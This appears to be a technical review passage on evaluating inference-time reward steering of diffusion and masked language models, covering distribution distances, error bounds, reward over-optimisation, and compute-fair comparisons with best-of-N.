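A sampler can get a high average reward without following the target distribution. The table compares five samplers in the two-token example with α = 1, where AB has probability 1/2 under the target.

| Sampler | Average reward | Reward minus KL from the base model | TV from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target distribution | 1.10 | 0.588 | 0 |
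| Base model | 0.22 | 0.220 | 0.40 |
| Always AB | 2.20 | −0.105 | 0.50 |
| Equal values for both half-finished texts | 0.76 | 0.478 | 0.22 |
| AB half the time, AA half the time | 1.10 | 0.182 | 0.28 |

Always printing AB gives twice the target's expected reward, but the resulting distribution is farther from the target than the unsteered base model's. The sampler that assigns equal value to "A, mask" and "B, mask" produces AB only 34.6 percent of the time. Its expected reward is lower than the target's, but its distribution is much closer to the target than that of the sampler that always prints AB. The sampler in the last row is the hardest to detect as wrong because it matches the target's average reward and even its distribution of rewards, with half its texts scoring log 9 and half scoring 0, but it never produces BB or BA.

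Reward minus KL is a stricter test because only the target distribution maximizes it. However, computing it requires the probability that the sampler gives each output, which is rarely available for samplers that resample or reject.

Reward and fidelity also conflict in image models. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of *Diffusion Tree Sampling*, the reward was the log-probability of a chosen class, so its maximum was 0. The second column gives a distance between the CLIP features of generated images and real images of that class.

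| Method | Average reward | Distance from real images |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the plug-in | −0.002 | 2.61 |
| Twisted Diffusion Sampler | −0.046 | 2.68 |
| SMC, base proposal | −0.102 | 1.41 |
| Diffusion Tree Sampling | −0.305 | 0.75 |
| SMC with gradients and a gradual tilt (DAS) | −0.584 | 0.82 |

The two methods with the highest rewards produced the samples farthest from the real images. The tree search would have ranked fourth out of five on reward alone.

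### Distances and how many samples they need

If the outputs can be listed, total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each output. To estimate it, draw n samples, count how often each output appears and compare the counts with the target. Even a perfect sampler will show some distance, because the counts fluctuate. For K equally likely outputs and n well above K, this apparent distance is about

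$$\sqrt{\frac{K}{2\pi n}}$$

For the four texts in the example, 1,000 samples from the target itself would have an estimated distance of about 0.02 from it, so 1,000 samples are easily enough to detect an error of 0.22. On a grid of 64 × 64 states, the estimated distance for 10,000 samples from the target would be about 0.26, and reducing it to 0.01 would take about 6.5 million samples. The method is unusable for a real text model because almost every sampled text is new, which keeps the estimate near 1.

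For images, total variation distance can also exaggerate small errors. Suppose the target contains only the numbers −1 and +1, and a sampler returns them with noise of standard deviation 0.01. The total variation distance is 1, although no one would notice the difference. The Wasserstein distance is only 0.01, because it measures how far the outputs have to move to match the target. This is one reason Moitra and colleagues state their guarantees in Wasserstein distance. Knowing the exact scores of a distribution with bounded support is enough to sample it accurately by that measure. A guarantee in total variation requires extra smoothness, such as scores that change at a limited rate.

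Missing a rare, distant cluster also affects the two distances differently. If 5 percent of the target lies ten units from the rest and a sampler misses all of it, the total variation distance is 0.05, while the Wasserstein distance (the square root of the average squared movement) is $\sqrt{0.05\times100}$, or about 2.2.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares average similarities instead of moving outputs. It requires a kernel k, a function that is large when two outputs are alike:

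$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb E[k(x,x')]+\mathbb E[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb E[k(x,y)]$$

where x and x′ are independent draws from the sampler and y and y′ from the target. Its sampling error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ in any number of dimensions, whereas in general the error of an estimated Wasserstein distance shrinks only like $n^{-1/d}$ in high dimension d. In ten dimensions, halving the latter can take about 1,000 times as many samples. But MMD depends on the kernel. A kernel that is too wide hardly distinguishes neighbouring clusters, and a kernel on CLIP features ignores whatever CLIP does not encode. For text, a kernel on embeddings makes MMD computable, with the same limitation.

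Both distances are normally computed from two sets of samples, one of which must come from the target. *Reinforced sequential Monte Carlo for amortised sampling* (2025) notes this requirement for MMD and for the Sinkhorn distance, a smoothed Wasserstein distance that is faster to compute. *Rethinking Losses for Diffusion Bridge Samplers* (2025) therefore uses the Sinkhorn distance only on synthetic problems, with 2,000 to 100,000 samples depending on the target. *No Trick, No Treat* (2025) uses 10,000 samples for MMD, and *One-Step Diffusion Samplers via Self-Distillation and Deterministic Flow* (2025) repeats each test 20 times with 2,000 samples.

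None of these numbers is reliable for every problem. Computing the same distance between two independent sets of target samples is more reliable because it shows how much of a measured distance is noise. Kim's grid test of VGAS included a similar comparison.

### Tests with a known target

Researchers usually build these tests in one or two dimensions, where they can calculate the target or sample from it directly. Ou and colleagues used a 64 × 64 grid of states, with a mixture of Gaussians as the base distribution and a quadratic reward. They measured the earth mover's distance, which is the Wasserstein distance with unsquared movements. Adding weights and resampling to their gradient and learned proposals brought the samples closer to the target. SMC with the learned proposal had the highest reward and the smallest distance even though its samples were less varied, so a small distance doesn't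 rule out some loss of variety. Ou and colleagues suspect that over-optimising the reward made the samples less varied.

*Diffusion Tree Sampling* runs two tests in the plane. In one, the base distribution is a ring of eight equally likely Gaussian clusters, and the reward makes each cluster about 4.5 times as likely as the one before. In the other, the base distribution fills alternate squares of a checkerboard, and the reward favours points near the centre. The paper reports each method's MMD from true target samples as the number of network passes grows to a million. The tree search came closer to the target than gradient guidance and several forms of SMC, and it kept improving with more compute. The gradient methods were unstable enough to need a cap on the size of their gradients.

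The ring of eight clusters is a good test of whether a sampler gets large proportions right, but a poor test of whether it finds rare outputs. The heaviest cluster has about 78 percent of the target's mass, and the four lightest together have about 0.25 percent. A sampler could miss all four of the lightest clusters and still have a total variation distance of only about 0.0025.

The same experiments separately compared the value estimates with soft values computed from 1,000 rollouts per state. Estimates from a one-step prediction or a single rollout had high bias and variance, and both were generally worse at higher noise. Passing rewards back through the tree reduced both. This kind of check helps explain failures because it can show that the values were wrong before the sampler used them.

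### A rare region in a Gaussian mixture

Madhow and colleagues tested Learnable Chernoff Baselines, their rejection method with a learned bound, on a target with a rare high-reward region. The two-dimensional base distribution has two round clusters of standard deviation 1, one centred at x = −5 with 5 percent of the mass and one at x = 5 with 95 percent. The reward is 1 if x is below −7 and 0 otherwise. A sample from the base model lands in the reward region with probability 0.05 × 0.023, or about 0.001.

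At α = 0.2, the target weights a point in the region e⁵ (about 148) times as heavily as a point outside it, so about 14 percent of its mass lies there. Madhow and colleagues first ran exact rejection at every step with learned values, which took 69 times the compute of an unguided sample. Using the learned bound instead took 5.5 times the compute of an unguided sample, and the resulting scatter plots were indistinguishable by eye from those of exact rejection.

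Both missed the true target. The paper plots the mismatch but does not report a distance, though another of its figures allows an estimate. Best-of-N needed N = 45 to put as much mass in the region as the learned bound did. With a base probability of 0.00114, best-of-45 lands in the region 5 percent of the time. The learned bound therefore put about 5 percent of its mass there, compared with 14 percent for the target, so its total variation distance from the target is at least 0.09.

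The learned values caused the error, since exact rejection adds none. Madhow and colleagues trained the value network on 70,000 paths, of which only about 80 would have ended in the region. Drawing three samples with the learned bound and keeping the best then brought the distribution close to the target, at ten times the base compute. This fits the estimate, because best-of-3 raises the share of samples in the region from 5 percent to 14 percent. But choosing three required already knowing the correct distribution. The method also worked because the reward has only two levels, so best-of-N mainly changes the share of samples in the region. With more levels, it would generally distort the proportions between them.

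### Reference samples from a real model

A real model's target distribution can't be sampled directly, but rejection sampling on finished outputs still produces exact samples. It draws x from the base model and keeps it with probability $\exp((r(x)-r_{\max})/\alpha)$. Because this requires no value estimates, comparing against its samples can reveal errors in those estimates. Importance weighting instead keeps every draw and weights it by $\exp(r(x)/\alpha)$. In the two-token example, rejection sampling accepts about 200 of 1,000 base texts, while the weighted set is equivalent to about 360 independent draws from the target, by the usual effective-sample-size formula. Both methods fail when high-reward outputs are too rare in the base model. In the mixture test, 10,000 base samples would include only about 11 in the high-reward region, and those 11 would have to represent 14 percent of the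 target.

The three-sentence story task is much easier, because LLaDA writes a perfect story 52 percent of the time. The published average reward and perfect rate of unguided stories almost determine the share of perfect stories in the target distribution. The next table compares this calculated share with the results of the two stepwise rejection methods, which used learned values. It also gives the expected number of complete stories drawn per accepted story if a sampler rejects only finished stories.

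| α | Target, perfect (%) | Stories drawn per accepted story | Exact stepwise rejection, perfect (%) | Learned bound, perfect (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72–73 | 1.4 | 64.4 | 65.0 |
| 0.3 | 81–83 | 1.6 | 70.6 | 74.2 |
| 0.1 | 98 | 1.9 | 83.2 | 81.8 |

The measured shares are uncertain by three or four percentage points, far less than the gap at α = 0.1. The total variation distance between two distributions is at least the difference in their probabilities of any one event, so the difference in perfect rate alone puts exact stepwise rejection at least about 0.14 from the target.

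At α = 0.1, rejecting finished stories would have sampled the true target using 1.9 times the unguided compute. Exact stepwise rejection took far more compute and was less accurate. The learned bound used 1.59 times the unguided compute, only a little less than rejecting finished stories, which needs no training and has no value error. This comparison depends on good outputs being common, as they are here.

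Madhow and colleagues found the learned bound more accurate than SMC, using exact stepwise rejection as the reference. They could not compute the distance between distributions of stories, so they compared how often each method's stories earned each of the four possible rewards. They ran SMC five times for each setting and generated as many stories with the learned bound as SMC produced in total. They also chose the best resampling threshold for SMC at each particle count.

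That test measures how well a sampler reproduces the learned-value distribution, not the target. Equal numbers of stories also don't provide equal evidence, because stories from one SMC run may share an ancestor. With eight particles, five SMC runs give 40 stories, but their reward frequencies fluctuate more than those of 40 independent stories. This tends to increase SMC's measured distance, although choosing the best threshold favours SMC.

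Sometimes the base model's own samples can serve as a simpler reference. In one MNIST test, *Diffusion Tree Sampling* rewarded all even digits equally, so their proportions under the target should roughly match those in the base model's samples, apart from differences in the classifier's confidence. The Twisted Diffusion Sampler produced too many twos and too few fours. Average reward could not show this imbalance, because a two and a four can earn the same reward.

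### The two-part error bound

The mixture and story tests both separate error from wrong values and error from imperfect sampling. Let $\hat p$ be the distribution produced by exact guided steps with the estimated values, and $\hat q$ the distribution that the sampler actually produces. By the triangle inequality,

$$\mathrm{TV}(\hat q,p^\star)\ \le\ \underbrace{\mathrm{TV}(\hat q,\hat p)}_{\text{sampling error}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{TV}(\hat p,p^\star)}_{\text{value error}}$$

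The value-error bound of Madhow and colleagues has a factor of $e^{2B}/2$, where B bounds the size of r/α. The proof compares $\hat p$ with $p^\star$ step by step. The average value error is measured on states that the base model visits, but the target may visit some of them up to $e^{2B}$ times as often. Turning value errors into differences between guided steps introduces another factor of up to $e^{2B}$. The proof then takes the square root of the product, $e^{4B}$, which gives $e^{2B}$.

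This factor rises from 3.7 at B = 1 to 11,000 at B = 5. The largest possible distance is 1, so the bound is informative only when it is below 1. With 32 steps and the same error at each, this requires a root-mean-square error per step below about 0.05 at B = 1 or 0.000016 at B = 5.

The bound can be loose even when B is small. In the two-token example, centring the reward gives B = 1.1 and a factor of 4.5. The two half-finished texts are equally likely under the base model, and their true values are 0.96 and 0. A sampler that assigns them equal values has a root-mean-square error of at least 0.48. The bound is then at least 2.15, although the actual distance is 0.22, so a large bound is not evidence that the sampler is bad.

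The sampling error is at most the sum of the average errors of the individual steps. For the learned bound, each step contributes at most

$$\frac{2\delta}{(1-c)^2}\,e^{J^\star+2\epsilon_0}$$

The user chooses δ, the permitted chance that a candidate's value exceeds the bound. The constant c limits that chance from any single state, $J^\star$ is the lowest achievable training objective, and $\epsilon_0$ accounts for training on a finite sample. The main LLaDA tests use δ = 0.5. With that value and c = 0.5, the fraction alone is 4. Even if the exponential were 1, δ would have to be about 0.0004 to guarantee a total sampling error below 0.1 over 32 steps. The experiments suggest that much larger values of δ work well, but the theorem does not explain why.

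The theorem also requires c to hold for every state, which nobody can verify. A second version allows exceptions and adds their probability to the bound. Madhow and colleagues checked 50 guided stories at α = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, drawing 20 candidates from each intermediate text. At each of five steps, one of the 50 stories broke the condition for c = 0.5. These exceptions add 5 × 0.02 = 0.10 to the bound, an estimate based on five failures.

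In both experiments, sampling error appears to contribute less to the gap from the target distribution than error in the value estimates. Sampling with the learned bound nearly matched exact rejection, but exact rejection was itself far from the target. More accurate value estimates would therefore help more than a smaller δ.

Both parts of the bound take the reward itself as correct. Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026), in *Steered Not Stirred*, study steering with cheap substitutes for a reward that is too expensive to query during sampling. If $\hat r$ is the substitute and both rewards have the same average under the base model, the KL divergence from the true target to the substitute's target is approximately

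$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}_p(r-\hat r)}{2\alpha^2}$$

when α is large. Suppose a substitute in the two-token example can see only the first token and predicts the average reward given that token. At α = 4 the formula gives 0.012, and the exact divergence is 0.016. The true average reward still rises, from 0.220 to 0.232, though the true target would reach 0.355. Sargood and colleagues prove more generally that a good enough substitute raises the true reward under weak steering, even if it misses some of what determines that reward. Such a gain can therefore accompany an error that no improvement in sampling would remove.

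### Finite-sample guarantees for avoiding bad outcomes

The value-error bound assumes a given accuracy but does not specify how much training data is needed to achieve it. Liang and Yu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, work this out for an objective that also penalises the worst outcomes. Their objective combines the average loss, defined as the negative reward, with the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average loss over the worst share s of outputs, such as the worst fifth. A weight λ between 0 and 1 sets how much these worst outputs count.

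For a fixed threshold η, the solution is an ordinary target distribution with a modified cost, in which any excess above η counts extra. With λ = 1 and s = 0.2, the excess counts five times. The remaining step is a one-dimensional search for the best η. The objective can have several local minima, so Liang and Yu add a small quadratic penalty, which makes the search reliable but slightly changes the target.

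Their guarantee adds the errors from the values and from the threshold. If costs lie between l and u, the values have root-mean-square error at most $\varepsilon_v$, and the threshold is within $\varepsilon_\eta$ of its best value, then

$$\mathrm{TV}\ \le\ \frac{\sqrt T\,\varepsilon_v}{2\alpha}\exp\!\left(\frac{u-l}{\alpha}\Big(1-\lambda+\frac{\lambda}{s}\Big)\right)+\frac{\lambda\,\varepsilon_\eta}{4\alpha s}$$

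with high probability over the training samples. Apart from logarithmic factors, halving the value error takes four times as many samples, and halving the threshold error takes sixteen times as many. This is a real advance on a bound that leaves the accuracy unspecified, but the value result assumes that the correct function is a linear combination of a fixed set of features. A neural network has no such guarantee.

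The exponential is again the obstacle. For a cost range of 1 and α = 1, the exponential and the 1/2 in front of it give a factor of 1.4 when λ = 0. Putting all the weight on the worst fifth raises the factor to 74. In the paper's synthetic experiment, the worst fifth of the base model's outputs had an average cost of 8.4, while the steered average was 0.59. The cost range is therefore at least 7.8, and the factor with all the weight on the worst fifth is above $10^{16}$.

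The theorem also assumes exact guided steps, but the experiments used SVDD and SMC, which are only approximate with a finite number of candidates or particles. Liang and Yu leave that error for future work. On the synthetic data, a mixture of heavy-tailed distributions in the plane, their version of SVDD lowered the average cost from 0.706 with ordinary SVDD to 0.587, and the average of the worst fifth from 1.34 to 1.02. These results show better control of bad outcomes but don't measure how close the samples are to the target. Some of the improvement may come from stronger steering, since costs above the threshold count five times. However, the method also had a better trade-off between tail costs and probability under the base model across four temperatures, which is evidence against that explanation.

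### Effective sample size and the normaliser

When no target samples are available, some checks use only the weights

$$w(x)=\frac{p(x)\exp(r(x)/\alpha)}{q(x)}$$

where q is the sampler's distribution. *Beyond ELBOs* (2024), a comparison of ways to measure samplers, defines the reverse effective sample size, which is the SMC measure of the same name divided by the number of samples. It equals 1 when all the weights are the same. The average weight estimates the normaliser Z. The average of log w is a lower bound on log Z, often called the ELBO, and multiplying it by α gives reward minus α times KL, the objective from the beginning.

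A low effective sample size is a clear warning, but a high one is weak evidence that the samples match the ideal distribution. A sampler that always outputs AB gives every sample the same weight, 0.9, so its effective sample size is a perfect 1, because the missing texts never receive a weight. Its estimate of the normaliser is 0.9 when the true value is 1.8, but this reveals the problem only to someone who knows the true value.

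The problem remains even if the sampler gives the missing texts a small probability. Suppose it writes AB 97 percent of the time and each other text 1 percent of the time. Its true effective sample size is 0.096, but there is a 54 percent chance that 20 samples will all be AB, which would make the estimate 1. The estimate is most misleading when the sampler has nearly lost part of the target. *Gradients should stay on Path* (2022) gives the same reason for not relying on reverse estimates. *Learning Boltzmann Generators via Constrained Mass Transport* (2025) reports only the reverse figure but acknowledges that it may miss lost modes.

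Samples from the target can reveal the loss. The average of log w over these samples, known as the EUBO, is an upper bound on log Z. For the 97 percent sampler, the lower bound is 0.02 and the upper bound is 1.73, while log Z is 0.59. For the sampler that always writes AB, the upper bound is infinite because the target contains texts that the sampler never produces. *Learned Reference-based Diffusion Sampling for multi-modal distributions* (2024) also estimates Z from target samples, as one over the average of 1/w. For the always-AB sampler, this gives 1.8 on average, which shows that the reverse estimate of 0.9 is too low.

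Steering has an advantage over the general sampling problems these checks were designed for, because the base model already produces exact draws from p. Averaging exp(r/α) over those draws estimates Z without using the steered sampler. SMC gives a second estimate, the product of its average weights and the initial value estimate. If the two estimates differ by more than their sampling errors, at least one is wrong.

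Agreement between the two methods is less conclusive, because both can miss the same rare region. In the Gaussian-mixture test, the true Z is 1.17. A batch of 100 base samples has an 89 percent chance of containing no point below −7, in which case its estimate of Z is exactly 1. An SMC run that also misses the region would return about the same estimate, with nearly equal weights.

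## Reading reward scores on full-size models

With a full-size model and a neural reward, researchers can rarely compare samples with the target distribution directly, so they report indirect measures. The reward used for steering shows how well the sampler found high scores. A second reward that the sampler never used shows whether the samples also score well by a different standard. Researchers usually report prompt fidelity, diversity and compute as well. The published results for TRI-TSMC, which learns a better proposal between rounds of sampling, include most of these measures and show how easily readers can misinterpret them.

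### TRI-TSMC on images

Wang and colleagues steered Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL toward a high ImageReward score. They did not use GenEval or HPS, another preference model, for steering.

| Method | SD 1.5: ImageReward | HPS | GenEval | SDXL: ImageReward | HPS | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, one image | 0.233 | 0.246 | 0.428 | 0.752 | 0.282 | 0.551 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.750 | 0.267 | 0.599 | 1.094 | 0.296 | 0.732 |
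| FK Steering, 4 particles | 0.718 | 0.261 | 0.553 | 1.076 | 0.292 | 0.665 |
| Best-of-8 | 0.945 | 0.276 | 0.670 | 1.195 | 0.301 | 0.811 |
| FK Steering, 8 particles | 0.930 | 0.270 | 0.630 | 1.238 | 0.298 | 0.723 |
| TRI-TSMC, two rounds of 4 | 0.979 | 0.270 | 0.601 | 1.275 | 0.300 | 0.660 |

TRI-TSMC has the highest ImageReward on both models, and best-of-8 leads on both of the other measures.

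The best-of-N rows help show how large the ImageReward lead is. If the scores of different images for one prompt are roughly Gaussian, the best of four should exceed the average by 1.03 standard deviations and the best of eight by 1.42. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, both rows fit a standard deviation of 0.50. TRI-TSMC's 0.979 is then about what best-of-9 would score, which is only one more image than best-of-8. On SDXL, the same estimate gives about 14 images, a larger gain.

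The GenEval column probably does not measure the single image a user would receive. In the tests of Best-of-N Guidance, Kim and colleagues also chose the best of four Stable Diffusion 1.5 images by ImageReward, but their GenEval score rose from about 0.43 to only 0.525, compared with 0.599 here. The score here is probably higher because Wang and colleagues count a prompt as correct if any of its images passes. They also describe HPS as a best-of-K score, which may mean the highest HPS among the K images. Both measures would then favour methods that end with eight images over TRI-TSMC, which ends with four. TRI-TSMC matches best-of-4 on GenEval for Stable Diffusion 1.5 but is clearly behind on SDXL, perhaps because its four final images are more alike.

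### Why a best-of-K score does not test the distribution

A best-of-K score is the highest reward among K outputs, so it doesn't describe the others. In the two-token example with α = 1, the average best-of-4 reward is 0.76 for the base model, 2.06 for the target distribution and 2.20 for a sampler that always writes AB. The sampler that writes AB half the time and AA half the time also scores 2.06, although it never produces two of the four texts.

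The image experiments used a nominal temperature of α = 0.05, so an image that scores 0.1 higher should receive 7.4 times the weight. With a standard deviation of 0.50, Gaussian scores would give the target an average ImageReward of 0.233 + 0.25/0.05, or about 5.2. Real scores don't extend that far, but the target's average would almost certainly be well above 0.98. None of the samplers in the table is likely to be close to its stated target, so the table is a comparison of how well the methods search with eight images.

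Diversity scores do not settle the question either, because the target is usually less varied than the base model. The Vendi score, a common measure, estimates the number of distinct outputs in a set from their pairwise similarities. It is 1 for four identical images, 4 for four completely different ones, and 1.75 if three are identical and one is completely different. The same formula, applied to the probabilities in the two-token example, gives 3.3 effective texts for the base model and 1.5 for the target at α = 0.5, so even a perfect sampler would lose more than half the variety. A loss of diversity counts against a method only if another method reaches the same reward while losing less.

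### TRI-TSMC on masked text

In the text experiments, Wang and colleagues steered a small masked model toward low perplexity under GPT-2. Every method except the base model drew 48 texts in total. A separate classifier scored grammatical acceptability. The last two columns show the share of words and of neighbouring word pairs that are distinct.

| Method | Perplexity | Grammar | Distinct words | Distinct pairs |
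|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, one text | 104.4 | 0.223 | 0.594 | 0.919 |
| Best-of-48 | 44.1 | 0.371 | 0.532 | 0.852 |
| FK Steering, perplexity only | 36.7 | 0.393 | 0.520 | 0.831 |
| FK Steering, perplexity and grammar | 31.1 | 0.710 | 0.525 | 0.820 |
| TRI-TSMC, perplexity and grammar | 29.8 | 0.727 | 0.488 | 0.774 |

The paper's main comparison is between TRI-TSMC and the version of FK Steering that used perplexity alone. But TRI-TSMC's reward also included 0.55 times the grammar score. At the nominal temperature of 0.1, a text with a grammar score of 1 gets 245 times the weight of an equally fluent text with a score of 0. Grammar was therefore not a held-out measure for TRI-TSMC, and the baseline was not steered to improve it.

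In an ablation, Wang and colleagues give FK Steering a mixed reward too, which closes about 80 percent of its gap with TRI-TSMC in perplexity and 95 percent in grammar. TRI-TSMC still scores slightly better on both, but its text is less varied. Most of the learned proposal's apparent advantage therefore came from the reward. The ablation does not give best-of-N the mixed reward, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gain requires steering.

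When perplexity was measured with Qwen2.5-1.5B instead of GPT-2, TRI-TSMC scored 9.9 and FK Steering with the mixed reward scored 11.7. FK Steering had the better grammar score, 0.739 against 0.712, and more distinct words, 0.463 against 0.389. The best-of-N results in this test are not usable. Both they and the base model's results match the GPT-2 results to three decimal places, so the perplexities probably come from the wrong language model.

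### When a higher reward means worse outputs

A reward model is an imperfect measure of what people want. Reward over-optimisation occurs when steering keeps raising the score while the real quality levels off or falls.

Suppose 90 percent of a base model's images are ordinary, with reward 0 and true quality 0. Then 9.9 percent are good, with reward 1 and quality 1. The last 0.1 percent contain an artefact that the reward model scores highly, with reward 2 but quality −1.

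| Sampler | Average reward | Average true quality | Images with the artefact (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| Target, α = 1 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.6 |
| Target, α = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 3.2 |
| Target, α = 0.25 | 1.22 | 0.26 | 32 |
| Target, α = 0.1 | 2.00 | −0.99 | 99.6 |
| Best-of-8 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.8 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 1.63 | −0.26 | 63 |

The target rows assume perfect sampling, so a more accurate sampler does not protect against a flawed reward. Best-of-8 has higher true quality here than the target at any temperature, because eight draws rarely include the artefact. Best-of-N is also vulnerable to a flawed reward once N is large. In selected robotics tests from *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), raising N increased the predicted reward of the chosen actions while their true reward fell.

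With images, the symptoms depend on the reward. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) notes that an aesthetic reward may favour a more attractive picture that omits details of the prompt, while a prompt-matching reward may lower visual quality. Universal Guidance also reduced prompt fidelity in Kim and colleagues' tests, as both the CLIP and GenEval scores showed.

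Meaningless text can have low perplexity. With only the Qwen perplexity reward, FK Steering produced fragments such as "Acut Listnt" and long runs of years. Repeated or familiar fragments can be easy for a language model to predict even if the passage makes no sense. Wang and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples don't show how often it occurs. Broken words can also raise the distinct-word score, so that score is a poor check without a measure of grammar.

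### Evidence from DAS

Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-Optimization*, studied the problem directly. Their method, DAS, is a form of SMC that moves particles along the gradient of the plug-in estimate. It also phases in the reward through a series of intermediate distributions,

$$\pi_t(x_t)\propto p_t(x_t)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\lambda_t}{\alpha}\,r(\hat x_0(x_t))\right)$$

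where $\lambda_t$ rises from 0 at pure noise to 1 before the end. This technique, called tempering, gives the reward little influence while the predictions are still blurry.

In one test, Stable Diffusion 1.5 was steered toward a high aesthetic score, with ImageReward as a held-out check. Without tempering, SMC over-optimised, and its images had low ImageReward scores even with 32 particles. With tempering, four or eight particles were enough for high scores on both. Tempering does not change the final target for a given α, so the sampler can cause over-optimisation even when the target does not. Tempering also kept the partly denoised images closer to those the base model normally produces, which suggests that strong early gradients had pushed them away in the runs without it.

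A related failure can occur without particles. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (Tang et al., 2025) describes a method that adjusts the sampler's random noise to increase the reward. The method sometimes produced high-scoring images outside the base model's range, so Tang et al. added a penalty for improbable noise. The target distribution excludes such images by definition, so they too are sampler errors.

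A low temperature is still risky with DAS. Its aesthetic experiments used α = 0.01, and at that temperature the target distribution gives an image that scores 0.1 higher about 22,000 times the weight. A sampler that followed this target more closely might do worse on the held-out reward than DAS did with 16 particles.

### How to detect over-optimisation

The most informative test is to vary α and plot a held-out score against the steered one. In the artefact example, true quality peaks near α = 0.35 and then falls while the reward continues to rise. *Value Gradient Guidance for Flow Matching Alignment* (2025) found a similar trade-off in fine-tuning, where a larger weight on the reward generally reduced diversity and moved the model further from its original distribution. *DeRaDiff* points out that fine-tuning a separate model at each strength takes a prohibitive amount of compute. Steering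 needs only new samples, so there is less reason to report a single α. The equivalent test for best-of-N is to vary N.

A held-out reward can reveal a problem that the steered reward does not. In another experiment by Kim, Kim and Park, a fine-tuning method and DAS had similar aesthetic scores (6.88 and 6.77), but the fine-tuned model scored −0.31 on the held-out ImageReward while DAS scored 1.25. The fine-tuned model's images were also less varied.

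Two reward models may share the same mistake, especially if both learned from human preference votes. GenEval's object detectors are a more independent check on ImageReward, although they cover only simple properties such as counts, colours and positions. In *Flash-BoN*, Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) recommend using separate models to choose images and to evaluate them. They found that selecting images with general vision-language models improved every evaluation measure by 6 to 14 percent.

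They also found that ImageReward rose by 270 percent when it both selected and evaluated the images, compared with 40 percent for HPSv3, and they suspect over-optimisation. The percentages are weak evidence of this, because ImageReward's zero point is arbitrary and even a small improvement on a base score near zero is a large percentage. The early plateau they report in ImageReward scores is a better reason to suspect it.

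Human ratings are the most direct check, and Wang and colleagues' results include none. In a useful test, people compare two images for the same prompt, one from each method, in random order and without labels. Reliably detecting a true preference of 60 percent for one method takes about 200 independent comparisons, and detecting a preference of 55 percent takes about 800.

### Counting all the compute

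Counts of diffusion-model passes, which many papers use, leave out the reward model, the decoder and any training. A fuller count per prompt is

$$C=n_{\text{model}}c_{\text{model}}+n_{\text{dec}}c_{\text{dec}}+n_{\text{reward}}c_{\text{reward}}+C_{\text{backward}}+\frac{C_{\text{train}}}{M}$$

where each n is a number of calls, each c is the time per call, and M is the number of prompts that share the training. Spread over 1,000 prompts, the Stitched Value Model's 10 GPU-hours for CLIP add 36 seconds to each. For TRI-TSMC, which trains again for every prompt, M is 1.

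In the image tests, TRI-TSMC and FK Steering with eight particles score each path at five points, so each makes 40 reward calls, compared with eight for best-of-8. How much time the extra calls add depends on the reward model. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* reports that one large vision-language model takes nearly 0.8 seconds per image and that ImageReward takes about one-twentieth as long. The 32 extra calls would take about 26 seconds with the large model and just over one second with ImageReward. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, TRI-TSMC's lead over best-of-8 disappears if its extra reward calls, decoder passes and 200 training updates together take longer than generating one more image.

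Rawal and colleagues show that the ranking of methods can reverse when they are compared at equal running time instead of equal model passes. On a 1.3-billion-parameter model, a breadth-first search that prunes partly denoised images was slightly better than best-of-N at a large number of model passes, but best-of-N was better at equal running time. They also gave each method up to 300 seconds per prompt and averaged its score over that period. Best-of-N beat all three search methods on every combination of three models and three benchmarks. On GenAI-Bench, it scored 0.60 to 0.65, while the best search method for each model scored 0.55 to 0.57. They did not test FK Steering, and a lighter reward model would have reduced the searches' disadvantage.

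Particle methods sometimes beat best-of-N. The table gives the highest ImageReward among four images in Kim and colleagues' tests. The two samplers are DDIM, which in its usual form adds no fresh noise, and DDPM, which adds noise at every step.

| Model and sampler | Best-of-4 | SMC, 4 particles |
|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, DDIM, 50 steps | 0.682 | 0.636 |
| SD 1.5, DDPM, 100 steps | 0.742 | 0.826 |
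| SDXL, DDIM, 50 steps | 1.140 | 1.093 |
| SDXL, DDPM, 100 steps | 1.228 | 1.264 |

SMC won only with the noisier sampler, as expected if copies of a particle follow the same path with the less noisy one. With two particles, SMC and best-of-2 had identical scores on every measure. This would happen if SMC resampled only when the effective sample size fell below half the number of particles, because half of two is one and the effective sample size is never less than one.

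The DAS experiments are also more favourable to steering. Kim, Kim and Park compared methods by total arithmetic operations, using up to 128 particles. DAS beat both best-of-N and plain SMC on PickScore, the reward it steered toward, and on HPSv2, which was held out. Best-of-N is a strong baseline, but steering with good gradients and a noisy sampler can beat it.

### A fair comparison

1. Give every method the same target distribution, which means the same base model with the same sampler settings, the same reward and the same stated α.
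2. Match the number of model passes and reward calls where possible. Otherwise, match the total running time on the same hardware, and include decoding, backward passes and training.
3. Give best-of-N the whole budget, and return the same number of outputs from each method. Kim and colleagues included a good baseline for a user who wants four images: draw five and keep the best four. This raised the average ImageReward from about 0 to 0.18 in 8.8 seconds, still well below the score of Best-of-N Guidance in slightly less time.
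4. Tune every method on separate prompts with equal effort. Wang and colleagues used different weighting rules for their two text rewards and different learning rates for their two image models, so the search for good settings is a real part of the cost.
5. Score the outputs that a user would receive. Report their average and best reward, a held-out reward, prompt fidelity and diversity, over a range of α or N.
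6. Repeat the test with several seeds and many prompts, and calculate the uncertainty from differences between methods on the same prompt. Three seeds on the same 100 prompts show how much the random noise matters, but not whether the ranking would hold for other prompts.
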